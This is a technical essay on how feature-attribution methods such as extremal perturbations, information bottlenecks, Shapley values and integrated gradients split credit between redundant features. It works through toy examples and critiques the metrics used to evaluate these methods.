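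The weight β has the same role as k. When Schulz and colleagues set β too high, the search discarded all the information and the probability of the correct class fell to 0. Similarly, the preservation game keeps neither feature when k is above 1.

The penalty on the masks above rises by the same amount for each additional unit of m, whereas a penalty on information rises faster as m approaches 1. *Restricting the Flow* gives a formula under which passing half of an activation that lies one standard deviation from its average incurs a penalty of 0.64 bits, and passing 90% of it incurs 3.19 bits. The penalty grows without limit as m approaches 1. Passing half of each of two such activations incurs 1.28 bits in total, much less than passing 90% of one.

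If later layers simply added the two signals together, IBA would therefore tend to split the credit between them. It might still keep only one signal if half-strength signals were too noisy for later layers to recognise. Schulz and colleagues say that images with several objects contain redundant information about the class, and that IBA "may discard some of the class evidence".

They also guarantee that the network does not need regions with zero bits for its prediction, though they add that it might still use information from such a region when no noise is present. Suppose IBA assigns all its bits to the left dog and none to the right. The right dog is unnecessary, as guaranteed, but so is the left dog. A reader who took bits as a sign of necessity would wrongly conclude that the network needs the left dog.

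### What decides a tie

When two regions score the same, details of the search unrelated to the model's reasoning determine which one it keeps. One such detail is the starting mask. Fong and colleagues start with everything kept, so both dogs begin equal. Wagner and colleagues usually start with nearly everything kept, drawing each mask value at random between 0.99 and 1. The table of partial masks shows that a difference this small can determine which patch is kept. IBA also adds random noise during the search, and Schulz and colleagues report that its heat maps may vary slightly between runs even with a single object.

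In the deletion game, the starting mask can determine whether the search finds any region to delete. At (1, 1) in the running example, fading either feature slightly leaves the output at 1 and increases the deletion penalty, so the search stays there even at k = 0.3, where deleting both features would lower the objective from 1 to 0.6. The search reaches (0, 0) only if m1 + m2 starts below 1. Fong and Vedaldi avoid getting stuck by starting from the smallest circle in the middle of the image that removes 99% of the score. If the image contains two redundant dogs, that circle has to cover enough of both.

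Smoothing also affects whether the search keeps one feature or both, but the effect depends on whether the mask allows partial values. Fong and Vedaldi penalise the cube of the difference between neighbouring mask values, so a step from 0 to 1/2 adds an eighth of the penalty of a step from 0 to 1. Two patches at half strength have twice as much border as one patch at full strength, but incur only a quarter of the penalty, so smoothing favours splitting the mask between both features. If every pixel must be fully kept or fully removed, smoothing favours a single region, because dividing a disc into two smaller discs with the same total area makes the border 41% longer.

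### When the choice carries information

In the unequal pair, min(1, x1 + 0.8·x2), the preservation game no longer has a tie. Keeping the first feature gives a loss of k − 1, keeping the second gives k − 0.8, and keeping both gives 2k − 1. For k between 0 and 1, keeping the first feature alone gives the lowest loss. Splitting the mask between the two doesn't help, because each unit of mask gives more output on the first feature. The choice is informative here because only the first feature reproduces the full output by itself. The deletion game still deletes both features if k is below 1/2.

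The answer (1, 0) does not show how much stronger the first feature is. The best mask would be (1, 0) whether the second feature had a strength of 0.8, a strength of 0.99, or no effect at all, although at 0.99 the two features would be almost interchangeable. With a difference of only 0.01, a real search might not find the stronger feature, since the starting mask or the smoothing could easily outweigh that difference.

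The search can also keep a weaker feature because it is smaller, since the search penalizes area. Suppose the second dog takes up half as much space as the first. Keeping the whole second dog now gives a loss of 0.5k − 0.8, compared with k − 1 for the whole first dog, so the weaker dog has the lower loss when k is above 0.4. If the search can keep parts of a dog, a mixture has an even lower loss for any k below 1, because all of the second dog plus a fifth of the first gives the full output with 0.7 of the first dog's area.

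After the search selects one dog, we can check whether that choice was informative or arbitrary by keeping only the other dog and running the model again. An output of 1 means the choice was arbitrary, 0.8 means the second dog is a weaker substitute, and 0 means it cannot replace the first. Fong and Vedaldi made a similar check for deletion when a mask for "chocolate sauce" highlighted a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They perturbed each by hand and found that perturbing the spoon lowered the score more.

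Repeating the search from different starting masks is less conclusive. If the selected dog changes, the two are probably close substitutes, but if it stays the same, the search may be breaking the tie the same way each time. The direct comparison requires someone to think of the second dog, whereas a method that lists every minimal sufficient set would find it anyway.

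## How do fair-division rules split the credit?

A search for the smallest region can stop once it has found one dog that suffices for the prediction. Fair-distribution attribution has to divide the whole rise in output among the features, so it also needs a rule for how much credit the second dog gets. The best-known rule, the Shapley value, gives each feature in the running example half the credit, as do integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. If one feature is larger than the other, the rules give different splits, even though either feature still suffices.

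### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose we start from the reference, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the resulting change in output. If we add the left dog first, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the left dog gets 1 and the right dog gets 0. If we add the right dog first, the credits swap. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders, so each dog gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

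With n features there are n! orders, but a feature's gain depends only on which features arrived before it. If S is that set, |S| its size, and v(S) the output when only S is present, the credit for feature i is the sum over every set S that doesn't contain i of

[|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

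With two features, the Shapley value is the average of the removal credit and the addition credit. For the unequal pair, min(1, x1 + 0.8·x2), removal gives (0.2, 0) and addition gives (1, 0.8), so the Shapley value is (0.6, 0.4). The Shapley value also assigns credit in the model that needs any two of three features, where removal and addition both give every feature zero. Each feature raises the output by 1 only when it is added second, which happens in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

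Averaging hides the difference between the two tests. The AND has removal credits of (1, 1) and addition credits of (0, 0), which again average to (1/2, 1/2), and the plain sum gets the same result. Equal credits of 1/2 therefore don't show whether the features are redundant, jointly required or independent. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) treats this as a defect. It proves that when either of two identical models is enough to give a value of 1, the Shapley value credits each with 1/2, although each is fully redundant given the other.

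The proof is correct, but *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes two questions that the proof treats as one. Attribution measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, while feature selection determines whether a feature is redundant once all the others are available. For feature selection, zero is the right answer for each of the two models.

### Which axioms force equal halves

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

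- Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the credits to add up to the rise in output.
- Symmetry requires equal credit for two features that bring the same gain to every set of other features. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this "a fair treatment of the input features".
- The null-feature axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output in any combination.
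- Linearity requires that if a model's output is the sum of two functions, each feature's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

Completeness and symmetry alone determine the split in the running example. The two dogs bring the same gains, so symmetry makes their credits equal. Completeness makes the credits sum to 1, so each dog gets 1/2.

Splitting the credit for the unequal pair takes all four rules. The pair's table of outputs is the sum of two parts. The first is 0.8 times the table for the running example, and the second is 0.2 times the table for a function that depends only on the first feature. In the first part, symmetry and completeness give each feature 0.4. In the second part, the second feature is a null feature, so the first gets the whole 0.2. Linearity lets us add the shares from the two parts, so the first feature gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.4.

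We get the other answers by giving up an axiom. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) describes semivalues, which satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null-feature axiom but don't have to satisfy completeness. A semivalue weights a feature's gains by how many features are already present. In the running example, a semivalue that puts weight a on arriving first and 1 − a on arriving second gives credits of (a, a). Setting a = 1 gives the addition test's credits, (1, 1), and setting a = 0 gives the removal test's, (0, 0). Only a = 1/2 satisfies completeness. If we keep completeness and drop symmetry, we can decide that the left dog always arrives first, which gives (1, 0).

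*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that completeness is the axiom that matters for explanation, because it ties the credits to the prediction. It adds, correctly, that the axioms cover only how a rule combines the outputs, not how the analyst represents a feature's absence. But completeness alone barely constrains the split between two redundant features, since it permits (1/2, 1/2), (0.9, 0.1) and even (2, −1).

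### Moving gradually from the reference to the input

The Shapley value switches each feature on in one step. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, raises all the features together along a straight line from the reference r to the input x. At a fraction α of the way, the features have the values r + α(x − r). Feature i receives

(x_i − r_i) × the integral, for α from 0 to 1, of the slope of f for feature i at that point.

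In the running example, the line passes through the points (α, α), where the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each feature is 1 until α = 1/2 and 0 afterwards. Each slope therefore averages 1/2 along the line, and each feature moves by 1, so each gets 1/2. Although the gradient at the input is zero, both features raise the output along the first half of the line.

DeepLIFT uses finite differences instead of slopes. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues use a saturated network with hidden unit h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) and output y = 1 − h. Between the reference and the input (1, 1), 1 − x1 − x2 falls by 2 and h falls by 1, so the ratio is 1/2. Each feature lowers 1 − x1 − x2 by 1, so the rule credits each feature with lowering h by 1/2 and raising y by 1/2.

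### When one feature is larger

If the input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 3), either feature alone still gives 1, so the table of on-and-off outputs is unchanged and the Shapley value is still (1/2, 1/2).

Integrated gradients now follows the points (α, 3α), whose sum reaches 1 at α = 1/4. The first feature gets 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 and the second gets 3 × 1/4 = 3/4. The Rescale rule gives the same credits. The quantity inside the hidden unit changes by −4 while h changes by −1, so the rule multiplies the sizes 1 and 3 by the ratio 1/4.

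Someone might defend either answer. Suppose a project needs one dollar, and one investor offers one dollar while another offers three. Each could have funded the project alone, so equal credit seems fair on that basis. If we instead divide credit by each investor's share of the total money offered, the second investor gets three quarters.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the second idea as an axiom called proportionality in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each feature's credit must be proportional to its value. They also use the example of investors, and admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. For example, a pixel that is three times as bright as another has not obviously contributed three times as much evidence.

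Shapley values and integrated gradients both have a symmetry axiom, but the axioms apply under different conditions. Shapley's compares the effects of switching each feature on or off, so it applies at (1, 3). The axiom for integrated gradients applies only if the two features also have the same value in the input and the same value in the reference. Their values differ at (1, 3), so it doesn't apply there.

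| Function and input | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| min(1, x1 + 0.8·x2) at (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.99) | (0.505, 0.495) | (1, 0) |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the fourth case, in which integrated gradients credits only the smaller feature because that feature sets the minimum. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. In the last row, a difference of 1% moves all the credit to the first feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that integrated gradients is undefined for the maximum at exactly (1, 1), because the slopes don't exist anywhere on the line.

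Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different credits for two networks that compute the same function. We can show this in the running example by replacing the hidden unit with max(0, c − x1), where c = max(0, 1 − x2). For nonnegative inputs, the output is still min(1, x1 + x2). But at (1, 3), the Rescale rule now passes through two capped units to reach the second feature, with ratios of 1/2 and 1/3, so that feature gets 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. The first gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. DeepLIFT's credits therefore change from (1/4, 3/4) to (1/2, 1/2), while integrated gradients gives (1/4, 3/4) for both networks.

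There is therefore no single fair split for methods to approximate. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that one attribution method is best, and note that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They also correct the 2017 claim that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies its original axioms, to which other researchers had found counterexamples. Their uniqueness results require additional axioms, such as proportionality, and a user who doesn't want those axioms has less reason to choose integrated gradients.

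### More than two sufficient features

When n features each suffice alone, only the first one added changes the prediction. Each feature is first in 1/n of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n. Integrated gradients also gives each feature 1/n for min(1, x1 + … + xn) when all the features are 1.

The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, splits the credit differently. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the average gain from adding a feature to a subset of the other features, with equal weight on every subset. If each of n features suffices, adding one produces a gain only when the subset is empty. That is one of 2^(n−1) subsets, so each feature gets 1/2^(n−1).

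| Sufficient features | Shapley value of each | Banzhaf value of each | Banzhaf total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The Banzhaf value keeps symmetry, linearity and the null-feature axiom, but gives up completeness. With ten sufficient features, nearly all the credit disappears.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that Banzhaf values are convenient to compute for tree models and often rank features much as Shapley values do. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) hypothesizes that the two rankings are the same for such models. The rankings can differ when many features are redundant. If the model with ten sufficient features also has an unrelated feature that always raises the output by 0.05, each redundant feature ranks above the unrelated one by Shapley value, at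 0.1, but far below it by Banzhaf value.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, use the Shapley and Banzhaf values to score features by how well they block adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in a few features so that the prediction changes. If an attack has to change two particular features, holding either one fixed is enough to block it, and both rules give each feature half the credit. If an attack has to change three features, the Shapley value gives each 1/3 of the credit and the Banzhaf value gives each 1/4.

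### Copies

A well-known objection is that, because each feature's share depends on n, duplicating a feature changes how the credit is split. If the second of two sufficient features is split into two identical copies, each still sufficient, the model behaves the same, but the first feature's Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the copies together get 2/3. In the search engine that pays publishers by attribution, one of two publishers with the same fact could raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posting its page twice, or to 9/10 by posting it nine times.

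In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove that if features have diminishing returns, so that each adds less when more of the others are present, then copying a feature never lowers the combined Shapley value of the original and its copy. When features are added in random order, only the first copy to arrive can add anything. With more copies, the first tends to arrive sooner, when fewer other features are present and the gain is larger. In one of their examples, a player adds on average 3 when it arrives first, 2 when second and 1 when third, for a Shapley value of 2. After it copies itself, the pair's combined value is 7/3.

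Without diminishing returns, copying a feature can reduce its total credit. In the AND, a feature that arrives before the other adds nothing. If we copy the second feature, the first feature's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the two copies together get only 1/3.

Adding a copy of a feature reduces the credit only of features that overlap with it. *What makes you unique?* (2021) shows this for a score that measures, in bits, how much a column of data helps to identify a person. An email address and a phone number, for instance, may be nearly perfect substitutes. Suppose another column carries 10 bits, of which 4 are still new to someone who knows the email address. With only these two columns, the other column's Shapley value is 10/2 + 4/2 = 7 bits. If we add the phone number as an exact copy of the email address, that value falls to 10/3 + (2/3) × 4 = 6 bits. If the column shared nothing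 with the email address, its value would be 10 bits with or without the phone number.

Han and colleagues also prove that a single copy leaves the copier's combined Banzhaf value unchanged. The Banzhaf value satisfies an axiom under which two features together get what they would get if merged into one. In the example, the second feature had 1/2, and its two copies have 1/4 each. A third copy would reduce their total to 3/8, so copying gains nothing. But the first copy still lowers the first feature's Banzhaf value from 1/2 to 1/4, a larger drop than under the Shapley value.

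Any adjustment to the Shapley formula that removes the objection must give up symmetry or completeness. If three features are interchangeable when switched on or off, symmetry requires that they get equal credit, and completeness then makes each credit 1/3.

Crediting groups gives up symmetry between individual features. Naudot and colleagues describe two versions. One treats the copies as a single unit, so the first feature and the unit get 1/2 each. The other, the Owen value, divides the credit between groups and then within each group, so the first feature gets 1/2 and each copy gets 1/4. Both restore the original split, but someone has to choose the groups. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the groups changes the game, so scores under different groupings aren't comparable. Grouping the copies is reasonable if they are two halves of one dog cut apart by a grid of patches, but if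 they are two separate dogs, the first feature's drop to 1/3 without grouping may be what the analyst wants.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) gives up completeness instead. It credits each feature with the largest gain it brings to any set of other features. A copy contributes the same as the original in any set, so adding one doesn't change the other features' credits. In the running example, each feature gets 1, whether there are two or twenty. The features of the AND also get 1 each, so this rule can't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity either.

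| Rule | First feature before the split | First feature after | Each copy | Total after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Owen value, copies grouped | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Largest gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

### Noise from the flat part of the line

In the running example, the second half of the line adds nothing to integrated gradients because both slopes are zero. In a real network, the output can stay level while the slopes for individual pixels remain large, if their effects cancel. Those pixels still receive credit, some of it positive and some negative.

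Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect on 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. They split each line at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. For Inception-v3, that point came on average 28% of the way along. The rest of the line accounts for only a tenth of the total credit, but the overall magnitude of its positive and negative credits was about 2.5 times that of the first stretch. The ratio was 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19. Completeness doesn't reveal the problem, because credits that cancel don't affect the total.

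They then used only the first stretch to compute the credits. To test the rankings, they removed pixels in order from most to least important and in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two effects on the output. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.28 with the first stretch, 0.25 with the whole line and 0.16 with the flat stretch alone. This suggests that leaving out the flat stretch modestly improves the ranking. The test concerns rankings on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether two redundant objects received equal credit.

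Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, keep the whole line but weight each slope by how fast the output is changing at that point, which gives the flat stretch no weight. The method violates completeness on the running example, although they state that it keeps the axioms of integrated gradients, including that one. The output rises at a rate of 2 during the first half of the line, so each feature gets 1 × 2 × 1/2 = 1. The credits total 2, but the output rises by only 1. The shares are still equal, so a heat map that showed only relative credit would look the same.

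Other remedies change the path along which gradients are averaged. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses circuit discovery, where averaging along a straight line between two sets of activations also gets stuck in saturated regions. It builds the path in steps, choosing each to bring the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, add an image's broad structure before its fine detail and report cleaner attribution maps than earlier path methods.

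Changing the route can make the split unequal. In the running example, on any route that never moves backwards, each feature's credit is the value it has reached when the sum reaches 1, so a route through (0.8, 0.2) gives credits of 0.8 and 0.2. If a route brings in a large, high-contrast dog before a small, faint one, the first dog may get most of the credit even though either suffices. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among routes that never move backwards, only the straight line both treats symmetric features alike and gives credits that don't depend on the units of measurement.

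Changing the path also can't help if the output doesn't rise between the reference and the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example in which the whole line lies in a flat region, so every feature gets zero credit. The same happens in the running example with a reference of (1/2, 1/2). Sarpong and Commey conclude that following a path reduces the saturation problem, but that the result still depends on the reference and the path.

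### Estimating Shapley values

Computing the exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all 2^n sets of n features, about a million for 20 features, so most software estimates it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP family of methods, describes several ways to estimate it. The estimates don't automatically satisfy the axioms.

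One method draws a separate random sample of orders for each feature. In the running example, the left dog might arrive first in 6 of its 10 sampled orders and the right dog in 7 of its own 10. Their credits would be 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to 1.3. Using the same orders for both dogs makes the total 1, because the credits in each order add up to 1, but the shares can still be unequal. Ten shared orders give exactly 0.5 each only about a quarter of the time. If they give 0.6 and 0.4, the result matches the exact answer for the unequal pair, and a reader might conclude that one dog is better evidence.

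Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for many sets of features and makes the credits add up to the right total. With both single-feature sets in the sample, it gives the running example (1/2, 1/2). If the sample included the left dog alone but not the right dog alone, the best fit would be (1, 0). Completeness would still hold, and nothing in the result would show that the tie had been broken by chance. No one would leave out a set with only two features, but with hundreds of image patches, any practical sample leaves out nearly all the possible sets.

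Deep SHAP saves time by combining Shapley values for small parts of a network with DeepLIFT's way of passing credit backward. Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the network is linear. Saturation is nonlinear, and at the input (1, 3) the Rescale rule's (1/4, 3/4) is far from the Shapley value. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed a similar error for min(x1, x2), where the Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller feature. They added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately to get closer to the Shapley value.

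## What did methods do when a real network was given two sufficient patches?

In 2022, Khakzar and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on a trained image network, using pairs of patches designed so that either patch alone would suffice for the prediction. Extremal perturbations and IBA tended to credit only one patch, as expected from their objectives, but the researchers' choice of metric makes many of the scores hard to interpret.

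### Making the patches

With an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which parts the network relies on, so Khakzar and colleagues used the network to make the evidence. They took a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and kept its weights fixed. They started from an image of random noise, which also served as the reference, and changed only the pixels inside two patches, A and B.

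Each patch has its own loss, a number that the optimisation tries to make as small as possible. Let v(A) be the network's output for the chosen class when only patch A is on the noise, v(B) the output when only patch B is, and v(A, B) the output with both. The loss for A is

[mismatch between the class output and a target value c] + (v(A, B) − v(B))².

The mismatch term turns the patch into evidence for the class. The squared term penalises any change that A makes when B is already present. The loss for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the optimisation lowers both losses together. If both squared terms reach zero, v(A), v(B) and v(A, B) are equal, as in the last three rows of the running example's table. The squared term also excludes the functions that resemble the running example, because it is (1 − 0)² = 1 for the AND and (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 for the plain sum.

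Optimising the pixels directly can easily end in a trivial solution that misses the target, so Khakzar and colleagues used a deep image prior. An untrained network with random weights generated the patch, and the optimisation adjusted that network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network tends to produce images with some of the low-level statistics of photographs, so the patches look somewhat like the class. They also kept moving the patches around the image during optimisation so that the result wouldn't depend on position.

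Khakzar and colleagues say the terms of the loss were difficult to balance, and they adjusted the terms' weights during the optimisation. Their results table doesn't show how closely the finished patches met the conditions.

The test is called feature saturation, but its losses only make the patches redundant. They constrain the output when a whole patch is present or absent, but not the gradient at the finished image. The network could therefore behave like max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), so a plain gradient won't necessarily assign these patches zero attribution.

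### The nine scores

For each image, Khakzar and colleagues added up the credit inside each patch. They scored each method by the correlation between the two totals across images, and intended a method that credits only one patch to score low.

| Method | How it assigns credit | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | Passes a signal back to the pixels and discards negative parts | 0.703 |
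| Gradient | Takes the slope of the output for each pixel | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM | Combines a deep layer's activations with their gradients | 0.243 |
| Deep SHAP | Passes approximate Shapley values back through the network | 0.221 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the slopes between the reference and the input | 0.212 |
| FullGrad | Combines gradients and bias terms from all layers | −0.130 |
| IBA | Adds noise to activations and keeps the information the prediction needs | −0.223 |
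| Grad-CAM++ | Uses the same ingredients as Grad-CAM with a different weighting | −0.571 |
| Extremal perturbations | Searches for a small region that preserves the output | −0.680 |

Khakzar and colleagues single out the result for extremal perturbations as notable. They say that the method could have kept part of each patch, but that statistically it converges to one. In their example images, IBA also gives more credit to one patch. The other methods mostly credited both patches, but Khakzar and colleagues urge caution because several of these methods also credit patches that have no effect on the output.

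The scores for Grad-CAM++ and IBA don't fit this account. Grad-CAM++ scores almost as low as extremal perturbations, although it doesn't search for a region and is designed to cover repeated objects. IBA searches for a small amount of sufficient information, but its score is much closer to zero.

### What the correlation measures

Khakzar and colleagues' metric, which they don't examine, doesn't measure how equally a method divides credit. Suppose a method satisfies completeness, puts all its credit on the two patches, and explains an output that rises by 1 in every image. If patch A gets credit a, patch B must get 1 − a. Whenever A's credit goes up, B's goes down by the same amount, so their correlation is exactly −1, however small the variation.

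The table shows four invented methods, each applied to three images. Its last column gives a more direct measure, the smaller credit divided by the larger, averaged over the images.

| Invented method | Credits to A and B in three images | Correlation | Smaller ÷ larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost equal split | (0.51, 0.49), (0.50, 0.50), (0.49, 0.51) | −1 | 0.97 |
| Random choice of one patch | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
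| Exactly equal split | (0.5, 0.5) each time | undefined | 1 |
| Ten times more to A, with varying brightness | (1, 0.1), (2, 0.2), (3, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 |

The almost equal split gets the same correlation as the random choice, while the method that strongly favours A gets the best possible score. In general, the correlation is positive if the sum of the two patches' credits varies more across images than their difference does. A method whose heat maps are much brighter for some images than for others will therefore tend to score high.

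If the credits to A and B are equally variable, which is plausible because both patches come from the same procedure, the correlation is

(variance of the total − variance of the difference) / (variance of the total + variance of the difference).

On that assumption, guided backpropagation's 0.703 means that the variance of the total was about 5.7 times that of the difference. For Grad-CAM++, the variance of the difference was about 3.7 times that of the total. Neither figure measures how unequal the credits were in a typical image, because a method could give A exactly 0.3 more than B in every image without affecting its score.

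The correlation of −0.680 for extremal perturbations is weak evidence that the method chooses one patch. If every mask had the same area and lay entirely on the two patches, covering more of one patch would mean covering equally less of the other. The correlation would then be −1, even if the mask always covered nearly half of each patch. The example images and the search's objective are better evidence that the method chooses one patch.

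The score for integrated gradients is puzzling for the opposite reason. If the noise image is the reference, the pixels outside the patches are the same in the reference and the input, so they get no credit. By completeness, the credits to A and B then add up to the rise in output. If that rise were the same in every image, the correlation would be −1, but it was 0.212. The rise may have varied, or the researchers may have used another reference or summed absolute values.

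Dividing the smaller credit by the larger avoids these problems, because neither brightness nor a fixed total affects the ratio. But the ratio is undefined when both credits are zero, so those images need to be counted separately, and negative credits need their own rule. An average of 0.5 could mean that B always gets half as much credit as A, or that the method splits the credit equally in half of the images and gives it all to one patch in the rest, so researchers should report the whole distribution. A heat map that marks the entire image evenly also gets a ratio of 1.

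### Deletion and insertion curves

Most comparisons of attribution methods use ordinary inputs rather than specially made patches, and remove or add parts in order of credit. For a deletion curve, researchers remove the highest-ranked parts first and record the output after each step. A good ranking should make the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, they start from the reference and add the highest-ranked parts first. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is better.

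*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) traces these scores to Fong and Vedaldi's deletion and preservation games. Researchers first measured the smallest mask that reached a chosen level of confidence. Using the area under the curve later removed the need to choose that level.

With redundant features, the two curves favour different answers. Suppose an image has ten parts. Two behave like the running example, and the other eight have no effect. The table gives the average output over the ten steps of each curve, both for this case and for one with an AND in place of the running example. Parts with equal credit are in random order.

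| Ranking | Running example: deletion | Running example: insertion | AND: deletion | AND: insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features at the top | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One feature at the top, the rest tied | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything tied | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the running example, the insertion score is perfect as soon as one of the features is ranked at the top, because adding it already brings the output to 1. The deletion score is much better when both are at the top, because the output stays at 1 until both are gone. A researcher who used only deletion would therefore conclude that a method should mark both features, but insertion scores give no reason to prefer that over marking one. For the AND, the insertion score is better when both are marked, and the deletion score is the same either way.

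Neither curve can test whether the two features get equal credit, since both depend only on the order in which features are ranked. Credits of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) both rank the two features above the background and get the same scores. The pointing game, another common test, checks only whether the brightest point of a heat map lies on the labelled object, so a map that peaks on either dog would pass.

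*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) similarly says that a high insertion score shows the retained pixels are sufficient along that particular sequence of images, but doesn't rule out another sufficient set elsewhere.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, which searches for a compact mask that preserves a chosen output. The paper's main comparison with nine other methods removes the least relevant pixels first, so a high curve is better. SEAMS scored 68.1 and 71.6 on two networks, while the best competitors scored 61.9 and 65.3. Removing pixels in this order has the same limitation as insertion. If one sufficient feature is ranked at the top, the output stays high until the end, wherever the other one ranks.

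They also kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest. SEAMS preserved a class probability of 74.2% on one network, against 56.4% for the next best method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. SEAMS and extremal perturbations both look for a small sufficient region, so these scores depend a lot on details other than the kind of answer a method gives. Running SEAMS for longer lowered its score on this test, from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels.

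The curves also show a pattern that redundancy could explain. Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted several removal methods to video and tested them on three networks. A method that removes about half of the regions at random and fits a linear model to the outputs had deletion scores of 0.15 to 0.19, while a method that removes one region at a time had scores of 0.24 to 0.33. One might expect this difference if other regions or frames often make up for the missing one. But the one-at-a-time method used about 200 test videos per explanation and the other used about 1,000, so the difference may just reflect the amount of sampling.

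*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) argues that the curves don't provide an independent check because they use the attribution's own ranking. It recommends instead removing a region that people have annotated. In its tests on models that estimate heart function from ultrasound clips, removing the ventricle from the two annotated frames and removing it throughout the clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it. That could happen if the other frames carry the same information, so using an annotated region avoids the problem of redundancy only if the annotation includes every copy.

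### Tests since 2022

Khakzar and colleagues' scores are four years old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine-method comparison on newer networks. Later tests have created redundancy in other ways.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks whose correct behaviour they knew in advance. One computes an OR of ten true-or-false inputs. When the output is true, their answer key divides the change in output equally among the true inputs, which corresponds to (1/2, 1/2) in the running example. For some other networks in the package, the key is the drop in output when one feature is removed, which would give (0, 0) for two true inputs of an OR. A low error on the OR test therefore shows only that a method agrees with equal division, and doesn't establish that equal division is right.

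The table gives the mean squared error for the hand-built network and for networks trained to do the same task.

| Method | Hand-built OR | Trained OR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.033 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| LIME, a linear model fitted to altered inputs | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.352 | 0.180 |
| Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |

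If each input is equally likely to be true or false, a method that gave every feature zero would have an error of about 0.09. LIME does only slightly better, and Kernel SHAP does worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that methods based on linear models do badly on strongly non-linear functions. For Kernel SHAP, too few samples seems a likelier cause, because it recovers the exact Shapley value for any function when it uses all subsets of the features. When the reference sets all inputs to false, that value is the equal split in the answer key.

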